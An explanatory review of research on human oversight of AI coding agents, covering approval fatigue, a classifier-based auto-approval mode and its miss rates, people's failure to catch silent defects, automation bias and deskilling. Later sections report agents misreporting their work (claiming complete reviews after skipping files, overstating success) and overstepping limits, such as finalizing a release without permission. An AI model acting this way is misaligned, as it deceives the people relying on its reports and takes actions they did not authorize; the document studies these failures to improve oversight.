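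Human involvement was also lower on complex tasks. Among agents that other companies and developers built on Anthropic's models, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

So experienced users probably pay attention, but Anthropic's data can't show that they catch more mistakes. Showing that would require knowing which interruptions prevented harm and which harmful actions nobody stopped. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's questions might be unnecessary or come at the wrong moment. The study also covers only one company's models and relies on labels from Claude, and privacy rules prevented researchers from checking the underlying sessions by hand.

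### Why routine approvals lose value

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approved 93% of permission prompts. It describes "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly have to approve actions stop paying close attention to what they're approving. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the approval rate was 97% by August.

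A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because an attentive person would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were fine. But when almost every command is fine, people have little reason to read the next prompt. Users still rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default (people could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the person may just be tired.

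Many prompts are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of these cases. In 80, users had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 they had approved a prompt that contained too little information (a few cases involved both). Prompts show the command instead of what it will do to the files, so a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains.

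Reviewing code carefully doesn't seem to make developers more careful with approval prompts. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference could easily be chance. However, developers who inspected the exact code changes did approve some risky actions less casually, perhaps because they had something concrete to check.

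Anthropic also commissioned a direct test of attention. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behavior was being measured. Partway through the session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

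The testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects, so 13.6% may be too low. The decline is better evidence of fatigue because the setting stayed the same. Still, people who click without reading get through prompts faster, so they may have made up more of the group that reached 50 prompts.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which people did much better. The 113 participants, who worked outside the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. They usually allowed a phone call to confirm a flight, but only 21% allowed a public post saying that the user was traveling. The prompts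 described each action in plain language, and there were only 18 of them. The experiment differs too much from the tester study for a direct comparison, but people can clearly make use of some approval prompts.

### Letting a classifier decide what needs a person

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 to reduce the number of prompts. A classifier, in this case a second AI model, reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it works:

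1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead without review. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and undo later.
2. The classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands and web requests. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not Claude's explanations, so Claude can't talk it into a bad decision.
3. A quick first check flags anything suspicious, and a slower one reasons about the flagged actions.
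4. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision returns to the person.

For example, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work on a project, and the agent tried to delete branches from the project's shared remote copy. The classifier should block the deletion, because it is hard to reverse and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

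The advantage of this design comes from how rare dangerous actions are. Let $d$ be the share of actions that are dangerous, $h$ the share of those that the classifier blocks, and $f$ the share of harmless actions it blocks by mistake. The probability that a blocked action is dangerous is

$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{blocked}) = \frac{dh}{dh + (1-d)f}$$

Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. A person who approves every action by hand sees 1,000 prompts, 999 of them for harmless actions. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and, in a separate study, 89% of dangerous ones. At those rates, it would block about five actions in 1,000, and nearly one in five of those would be dangerous, so a person would have much more reason to read a prompt about one of them. This is a rough illustration, since the one in 1,000 is invented and the two rates come from different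 sets of actions.

In the March tests, the classifier missed about nine (17%) of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had actually attempted while trying to be helpful. In most of these cases, it identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as permitted by the user. Anthropic says auto mode is a big improvement on having no checks but doesn't replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

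The 89% comes from Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers. Auto mode blocked 800 of the commands that testers had approved, and testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed. Testers and auto mode both allowed another 110. The classifier's block rate didn't fall as sessions got longer.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The figures also don't measure how common such harm is in unflagged sessions.

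Because of these results, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans, starting on August 14. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* documentation lists it as the built-in starting mode for terminal sessions in current versions of Claude Code. In auto mode, Claude keeps working without frequent approval prompts, and the user can switch back to manual approval at any time. Claude still asks the user its own questions, and it still asks before taking actions that the user's rules require it to ask about.

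The independent developer Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through. He wants more independent evidence, especially on attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads, and prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, has a similar system called Auto-review, now the default for new users. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, reports that the system's classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. The classifier can open files before deciding, which helps with commands that run a script. The agent can often find another way after a block, so only about 7% of chats include at least one interruption for the user. Gomes and McPeak don't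 report how many dangerous actions the classifier misses, so these figures don't show how safe the system is.

Yan's experiment found no sign that people read prompts more carefully when they get fewer of them. In one group, a model approved 8 of the 18 actions and passed the other 10 to the participant, including all seven that went too far. Participants blocked 53.9% of those seven, compared with 59.6% in the group that approved everything by hand. But participants spent only about two minutes making decisions, probably too little time to develop approval fatigue, so fewer prompts could still help over a working day.

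Letting people set their own rules in advance didn't help either. For each of four kinds of action, such as spending money, participants in another group could let the assistant act, make it ask first, or forbid the action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still made most decisions when the assistant was about to act, and they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they saw. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of overreaching actions.

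Classifiers also leave people to catch misunderstood requests, the most common reason developers intervened. Auto mode looks for actions that are destructive or go beyond what the user authorized, so if Claude misunderstands a request and makes harmless edits to the wrong part of a program, those edits go through. A user approving edits manually might notice the wrong file name in a prompt, but in auto mode they have to catch the mistake while watching Claude work or after it has finished.

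## A laboratory study of people checking finished-looking code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people catch silent defects, which are errors in finished work that the available checks don't reveal. Thirty-six people wrote short programs with a coding agent and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects they were given.

The researchers planted those defects, but agents also produce many themselves. *FeatureArc* (2026) tested agents that added features to software in stages. When a stage ended with the agent's own tests passing, the code passed hidden tests only 52.7% of the time. *TinyMonOS* (2026), which documents an operating system written entirely by AI, describes a bug that went unnoticed because the code that wrote lists and the code that read them used the same wrong formula. The errors cancelled out until a program had to read a list written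 by other software.

Dissanayake and colleagues started by interviewing 12 regular AI users. They checked less when the stakes were low, they were in a hurry, or the AI had been right for a while. One participant scrolled through YouTube while the agent worked. Some skipped checks on purpose, but another said that when busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly". Another participant started paying attention again after the AI cited an article that didn't exist, which gave the researchers the idea of comparing obvious errors with ones that are easy to miss.

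### The tasks and the passing checks

Participants saw a task description, a code editor, a panel for talking to the agent and an area for running the code on their own inputs. The agent put its code straight into the editor. Participants then had to run "pre-merge checks", automated tests that code must pass before it joins the rest of a project. They couldn't see the contents of these tests, and the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality and didn't guarantee that the code met every requirement.

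Each participant did six Python tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct for one task, silently wrong for another and visibly wrong for the third. The visibly wrong code failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. Between rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had really done.

In the billing task, the program had to add up each member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The agent's code ignored the refunds too. With some invented amounts, these are the totals that different tests would produce:

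| Test | Correct total | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|
| A $40 charge | $40 | $40 |
| A $40 charge and a cancelled $25 charge | $40 | $40 |
| A $40 charge and a $40 refund | $0 | $40 |

Only the last test exposes the defect, though reading the code closely would also reveal it. The middle test is sensible, but it would leave a careful person more confident in broken code.

Billing turned out to be the easiest of the six:

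| Task | What the agent's code did wrong | Fixed | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |
| Tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Waitlist | Kept a member's first listed request, even if another was earlier | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Equipment | Kept a machine's first listed status, even if another was newer | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
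| Attendance | Dropped members from their other classes if they attended several | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Conflicts | Merged back-to-back classes into one | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |

The overall rate of 39% therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. With six defects like the one in billing, people would have seemed fairly good at checking code.

### Confidence, time and skill

In 34 of the 43 cases where people missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect (4.30 against 4.12 in the first round, and 4.22 against 3.94 in the second).

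Confidence hardly fell on the tasks where it should have. A high rating isn't unreasonable in itself, since someone who missed both silent defects could still have handed in correct work on the other four tasks.

People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 for fixed defects and 3.49 for missed ones. People who fixed one defect and missed the other usually said they had checked the fixed one more thoroughly. But finding a bug probably makes people feel thorough, so the ratings may partly reflect the result.

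Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so this doesn't show that they would have caught the missed defects with five more minutes. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing on the tasks where they resolved the defect (62% against 43%), which fits with reading and thinking.

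Programming skill predicted success. Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so learning to delegate to an agent doesn't seem to teach people how to check its work.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) found similar overconfidence among 86 Python programmers. An assertion is a line of code that automatically checks whether a program's result meets a stated condition. The programmers judged correct assertions accurately 74% of the time and incorrect ones 49% of the time, with about the same confidence. Explanations in plain English didn't help overall, and poor ones raised confidence. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to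 read an agent's tests instead of its code.

### Where the checking broke down

Nearly everyone did something beyond the required checks. Dissanayake and colleagues traced what people did on each task, and the 43 failures break down like this:

| How far the person got | Missed defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its work | 23 |
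| Tested a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognizing it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

Most of the difficulty was in working out what to test. In two-thirds of the failures, the person never tested a specific risk. When people ran a test that could expose the defect, they fixed it in 26 of 35 cases.

One participant managed this on the tags task by noticing that the supplied example didn't mix upper and lower case. Another copied the instructions to the agent and asked it to handle edge cases, which left the agent to work out what they were. Despite the warning, a third assumed the solution was correct because the checks had passed. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) lists the same trust in passing tests among the shortcuts working developers use to review agents'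 code.

People fixed 51% of silent defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they more often recognized a defect when they saw one. One participant said that learning about a failure in the first round "made me think there might be a trap". Practice and the suspicion that comes from being in an experiment could each explain some of the gain. Still, the improvement suggests that people can learn to check better if someone tells them what they missed.

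### The effect of a visible failure

Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the two. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful and that one success is enough to undo this, though they call the evidence preliminary.

People caught 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure. If extra care had simply worn off, the rate should have returned to about 39%, but it fell to 9%, which makes this explanation look less convincing. Perhaps a success after a failure makes people unusually trusting, but the 11 tasks came from just six people, so chance or differences between people could account for much of the drop. By the second round, everyone had also seen a visible failure in the first.

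### What the study can't show

Everyone used the same interface, so we can't tell from the study whether turn-based chat made the defects harder to find than another format would have. People might miss the refund bug just as often if a human colleague handed them the same file with the same passing checks.

Everyone also got the warning about the checks, so its effect is unknown. Warnings may do some good. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of people told that the AI could make mistakes later said they had noticed some, compared with 82% of those who hadn't been told. But saying you noticed errors is easier than catching a particular one.

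It's hard to know whether people would do better or worse in real work. Real projects are larger, which makes bugs harder to find. But participants had no stake in the imaginary gym, and one said the tasks felt low-stakes. Someone who runs a real gym would probably think of refunds, or learn about them from a customer's complaint.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, where they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. Handing in broken code because the checks passed looks most like an error of omission.

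Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. As in the coding study, expertise reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

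The closest parallel to a passing check comes from a study of ten breast-screening readers. When the AI failed to flag a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 39%, compared with 71% when they worked without the AI. Both studies included far more AI errors than a clinic would see, so they show that people can be misled but not how often it happens.

Effort matters too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested labels and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra work. In the coding study, running the supplied checks was easy, but testing refunds required someone to think of refunds first.

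A more encouraging result comes from *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), in which people supervising an agent were less likely to fall for manipulative web pages in 14 of 16 tasks. They often stopped the agent when it did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. This works only if the mistake is visible. People also paid less attention to the rest of the page.

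### Making people answer first

A possible remedy is to make people commit to their own judgment before they see the AI's. This is a cognitive forcing function, a design that pushes people to think before they accept an answer.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such designs with 199 people. Participants looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavor. A simulated AI made suggestions and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people had to answer before seeing its suggestion, some had to click a button to see it, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it.

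| Condition | Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Made the best replacement, all questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 17% |
| AI suggestion shown immediately | 8% | 35% |
| AI suggestion with a forcing design | 27% | 33% |

The forcing designs recovered almost half of what people lost by seeing a wrong suggestion, but they didn't improve results overall. People also found them more complex than the ordinary designs. Most of the benefit went to people who enjoy effortful thinking, and they liked the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones.

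The three designs didn't differ significantly, so there may be nothing special about answering first. Even a 30-second wait may help, presumably because people use it to form their own view. Turn-based chat often makes people wait, but the wait won't help someone who spends it watching videos.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports a more serious limit. In its first experiment, 150 people judged defendants' guilt from witness statements. In the case where the AI was wrong, 66% of those who judged before seeing its assessment were right, compared with 37% of those who judged afterwards. But when the first group then saw the AI's wrong assessment and could confirm or change their judgment, only 43% of their decisions were right. The other group scored 34% at the same step, and the difference between the groups could easily be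 chance.

A second experiment with 260 people gave much the same result. So an independent judgment may be better, but people don't necessarily stick to it. Agudo and colleagues suggest that a third party should settle disagreements between the person and the AI. (In the first experiment, people who judged first also did worse when the AI was right. The second found no significant cost of this kind.)

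For code, committing first could mean writing down the expected result before running a test. A participant who had written "$0" for the refund test would find it hard to overlook a result of $40. This might have helped in the five cases where people produced evidence of a defect and didn't recognize it. It would help less with people who never thought of a specific test. They might need a question like "which requirement haven't you tried?"

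How much people over-rely on an AI's plan seems to depend on which question they are asked while reviewing it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans for writing tasks. Asking them to identify the plan's assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding mental effort. People found it more helpful to be asked what would happen if a step changed. Asking both questions may have been no better than asking neither, or even worse.

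### Does supervising agents wear people down?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem gets worse with time because "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation". The more work a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails. An agent's supervisor has to follow plans and actions that come faster than anyone can read them. They say supervisors take shortcuts, tire of approving things, and gradually lose the skills they need to notice mistakes.

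Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If companies treat approvals as a sign of good work, tired people's approvals will end up in the training data. Training would then favor confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make careful review even less likely.

Their remedies include asking people to commit to a judgment first, planting known errors to see whether reviewers still catch them, enforcing breaks, and having people regularly do the work without AI. They acknowledge that measuring reviewers' attention is a form of workplace surveillance. They answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent takes actions people have to authorize.

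The argument is plausible, but much of the evidence shows that people rely on a tool while they have it, not that they lose the ability to work without it. A radiologist who follows an AI's wrong suggestion might still do well without the AI. The feedback loop is also a prediction, and the paper doesn't show that anyone has observed it in a deployed agent. In the coding study, people who often delegated work to agents were no worse at finding defects, although the study didn't follow anyone over time.

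To show that people lose skills, researchers have to measure unaided performance before and after people use AI. Two studies of colonoscopy did this and got different results. In the Polish study that Sánchez reviews, 19 experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unaided examinations before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. The study covered only three months on either side, and changes in the patients or the season could explain the drop.

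*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before they had the AI and 27.2% after it was taken away. The rate for less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the change wasn't significant after adjusting for differences between patients. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest loss of skill, but they show no sign of a loss as large as the one in Poland.

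Colonoscopy may also understate how much skill people could lose by relying on AI. The doctor still examines the whole colon while the AI points things out, so the doctor keeps practicing. A programmer who hands an agent the entire job may not write any code, and one person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed already felt their coding skills were "getting rusty".

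## Reports and logs reviewed after an agent has worked

A manager who asks an agent on Monday to organize the offsite and returns on Friday first reads a completion report, in which the agent says what it did and whether it succeeded. There may also be a log of every search, email and payment, though few managers will read all of it. Reviewing the work afterward is convenient because the manager can set aside an hour, go through several agents' reports together, and check a few closely while skimming the rest.

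The drawback of reviewing an agent's work afterwards is that by Friday, a mistake made on Monday has had four days to take effect. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something an agent had done. About 90% of these led only to wasted effort or lost trust. Another 8% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, such as finalizing a release without permission. Serious damage may have been rare partly because developers were there to object, and Tang and colleagues doubt that this protection will last as agents do longer jobs in the background.

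Rolling the agent back to an earlier point often doesn't help. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would leave the account renamed. Wang and colleagues had Claude analyze 95 failed runs, and Claude judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35. In most of the others, the agent would have repeated the same bad plan.

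### How often reports are wrong

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, measured how accurately coding agents report on real work. They randomly sampled 500 sessions from SWE-chat, the public collection of coding sessions, and got 435 usable reports, one per session. They compared each report with the conversation and the agent's actions up to that point. They counted a claim as unfaithful if it contradicted these records or went further than the records supported. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more.

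About a fifth of the individual claims in the reports were unfaithful, judging from the published scores of an automatic detector that Yang and colleagues also built. That is lower than the 37% figure for whole reports because a report usually makes several claims.

A separate analysis covered 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were inaccurate or unsupported. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. Two of these agents had real evidence, but it didn't support their claims. One merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong repository, so the user's pull request never received the changes. The other reported that a new fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had examined the previous version.

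Dealing with a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of agent time. The median agent time was 5.6 minutes, so a few difficult cases raise the average. These times don't include people's reading and typing.

Tang and colleagues found inaccurate self-reporting in 22.6% of their episodes. These episodes are all problems that developers complained about, so the figure can't be compared with the 37%. The share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, but problems per user message fell in that time, so misreporting may not have become more common overall. The growth wasn't statistically significant when code editors and command-line tools were analyzed separately. Part of the growth could come from a shift towards command-line agents, where misreporting makes up a larger share of complaints.

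Agents rarely corrected themselves. Only 9% of the episodes were visibly resolved, and in 91% of those the developer had to object first. A developer who accepts the agent's report without objecting is therefore unlikely to get a correction.

An agent's admission of failure seems more trustworthy than its claim of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) describes tests in which coding agents built or improved other agents. Nine of the coding agents' final reports conflicted with the records, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion did. A reviewer looking for false claims should therefore start with the reports of success.

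An agent can also truthfully say that it ran the tests and still be wrong that it finished the work. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) documents 13 confirmed over-claims in a comparison of four coding agents. The two agents whose commands the author could read had run their tests before the final message in all 288 steps.

### Reviews that skip some of the files

It is easy to check whether an agent opened a file, even when it is difficult to check whether code works. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models five review jobs, such as auditing a billing service or vetting mathematical proofs. Each job's files fit within the amount of text each model could handle at once. The researchers counted a file as read if the agent saw even one line that appeared nowhere else.

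Agents still left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The table shows what they told the user in those cases.

| Model | Read every file | Of the incomplete reviews: admitted it | Didn't mention it | Claimed to be complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
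| All 12 models | 32% | 20% | 28% | 53% |

Grok's reports rarely contained an outright false claim, but they usually omitted the gap in its coverage. Opus 5 always described its coverage, but incorrectly more often than not. A reader who checks only for false statements would rate Grok far too highly.

Each job contained one to four planted defects, and agents that left files unread missed more of them. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had read something from every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 77%, but their users knew that more checking was needed.

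In a separate experiment with six models, Smyth and colleagues required agents to share the work with subagents, extra copies that each take a part. The agents then read more of the files. But when a review was still incomplete, the report was misleading 83% to 100% of the time, depending on the model.

These rates probably overstate the problem for ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues made the jobs long and scattered the evidence across files because simpler jobs didn't reliably produce the behavior. They also refined the jobs mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may bias the results against Anthropic's models.

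### What the laboratories report

Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.8 is much less likely than any earlier Anthropic model to fail to report flawed code. In one of the company's tests, the model receives a prewritten record of a coding session, including failures that a user would probably miss, and has to summarize the work. Opus 4.8 did not disclose the failures 3.7% of the time.

That is far below the 59% of incomplete reviews that the newer Opus 5 misrepresented in Smyth and colleagues' study, but the tests are very different. Summarizing a short record with a few failures in it is easier than keeping track of which of many files you never opened, so we can't infer much about one kind of report from a low rate on the other.

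Laboratories also describe problems without giving rates. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarizes Anthropic's account of 886 internal sessions with Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic identified six recurring failures, including skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors it found when GPT-5.6 models wrote code.

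Training may be partly responsible, for much the same reason that it may discourage questions. A grader who sees only the final message can't distinguish finished work from a convincing claim to have finished. OpenAI gave this explanation for false claims by its earlier model o3, then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Smyth and colleagues didn't test what caused this, and the rate might have been higher without the training on impossible tasks.

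### Checking the log

The log often contains the evidence a reviewer needs to find an agent's mistake. In 72% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, something in the record contradicted the agent's mistaken belief before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it.

But finding that evidence takes skill. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), two people read 40 agent logs and judged, among other things, whether the agent had verified its work. Their agreement on this was only 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In Yang and colleagues' study, two of the researchers reached 0.76 when sorting disputed claims by type of error. The tasks differ, but it makes sense that a log is easier to use when the reader is checking one particular claim.

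Software can do some of this checking. Yang and colleagues' detector compares every claim in a report with the log. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same underlying model, given only a one-line request to find unfaithful claims, found 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Both tests used public coding projects, so the detector might do worse on a company's private systems.

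### Eight tutors and 2,493 interactions

Somebody also has to keep reviewing finished work. Faas and colleagues followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. The course had an AI learning assistant, which 159 students used for weekly exercises. Alongside teaching and grading, the tutors had to read at least five anonymized chats a week and write comments on how the assistant should have behaved.

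The term produced 2,493 interactions, and the tutors skipped most of them. The exact share covered by the quota is unclear because Faas and colleagues don't specify whether the five conversations were per tutor or whether an interaction is a whole conversation. If an interaction is a whole conversation, a quota of five per tutor comes to 8 × 5 × 12 = 480 conversations over 12 weeks, or 19% of the total. A single quota of five shared by all the tutors comes to 60 conversations, or 2.4%. Both figures assume that no two tutors reviewed the same conversation.

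A sample can still be useful, depending on the kind of error. If tutors read a random share $q$ of the chats, and a fault appears in $k$ of them, the chance that they see it at least once is roughly

$$1 - (1 - q)^k$$

With $q = 0.19$, reviewers have an 88% chance of seeing a fault that appears in ten chats, but only a 19% chance of seeing a single disastrous answer. With $q = 0.024$, the chances fall to 22% and 2.4%. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to discover that an assistant habitually gives away too much of the solution, but a poor way to protect a single student who got dangerously bad advice.

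Seeing the same fault repeatedly also made the work dull. Tutors called it "tiring", "boring" and "like a chore". The workload was manageable, but one tutor said the work was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", because a tutor's job was to help students. Others didn't know whether their comments changed anything.

After the first workshop, Faas and colleagues designed six changes, which they introduced in week 9:

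| Change | What it did | How it went |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Let tutors choose chats by features such as length | Tutors liked the control and found the work less dull |
| Peer sharing | Let tutors post a chat for the others to discuss | Created "a sense of community" |
| Feedback inbox | Gave tutors comments on their reviews | Useful, but tutors wanted it more often |
| Change to the assistant | Revised its instructions using the tutors' comments | Tutors valued it, but it happened only once |
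| Student messaging | Let tutors write to the student | Allowed more direct help, but little connection, since students were anonymous and couldn't reply |
| Save for later | Let tutors set a chat aside | Little discussed, though one tutor used it to bring chats to colleagues |

The filter helped most with boredom, but when tutors pick the chats they find interesting, the sample is no longer random and the formula above no longer applies. The study didn't measure this drawback. A course could require tutors to review a few random chats each week and let them choose the rest.

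The lecturer wanted to establish the quality of the comments before letting them affect students, so the comments led to only one change in the assistant. After that change, tutors again wrote comments without seeing any result, so doubts persisted about whether the feedback mattered.

The tutors also had no agreed standard for good assistant behavior. One tutor noticed that they had judged something to be a problem in one chat but not in another. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can reveal such disagreements but can't settle them, because someone responsible for the course has to decide how much help the assistant should give.

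The study had only eight tutors and about three weeks of the new interface, so it can't establish how large any of these effects were. It also didn't measure whether the reviews improved the assistant for students. But it suggests that a review quota will be hard to sustain if reviewers never find out what happens to their comments.

### What review costs

Companies can compare AI systems by how much human review each one needs. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did this for 16 systems on 750 clinical audits. One question was whether a patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave an answer and stated its confidence. The plan was to accept answers above a confidence threshold and send the rest to a person.

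Let $c$ be the share of answers accepted automatically, $a$ the accuracy of those answers and $a_h$ the share of reviewed cases that end up right. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

$$R = c\,a + (1-c)\,a_h$$

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate without review, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet a 76% target, GPT-5.4 needed a person to review 39.2% of its cases, and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. Over 1,000 audits, GPT-5.4 would need 96 more reviews than Sonnet 5, or 16 more hours of work if each review takes ten minutes.

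The difference arises because Sonnet 5's confidence more reliably indicated when it was wrong than GPT-5.4's did. Putting the paper's figures into the formula gives an accuracy of about 84% for the Sonnet 5 answers accepted without review and 78% for the GPT-5.4 ones.

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 qualified for the same reliability target, but their estimated reliabilities were different, at 85.6% and 82.8%. Both exceeded the target because Chatrath and colleagues added a safety margin when choosing the thresholds. The excess varies between systems, so comparisons at a single target are unreliable. Qwen 3.7 Plus, for example, needed almost twice as much review as MiniMax M3, even though the two were equally accurate on their own and Qwen's confidence was more informative.

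The larger problem is that Chatrath and colleagues had no one review the cases and instead assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would end up right. Sonnet 5 would still qualify if that figure were 68%, but GPT-5.4 would need about 81%. Since people often miss errors in work that looks finished, a company should measure its own reviewers' accuracy before relying on the 90% figure.

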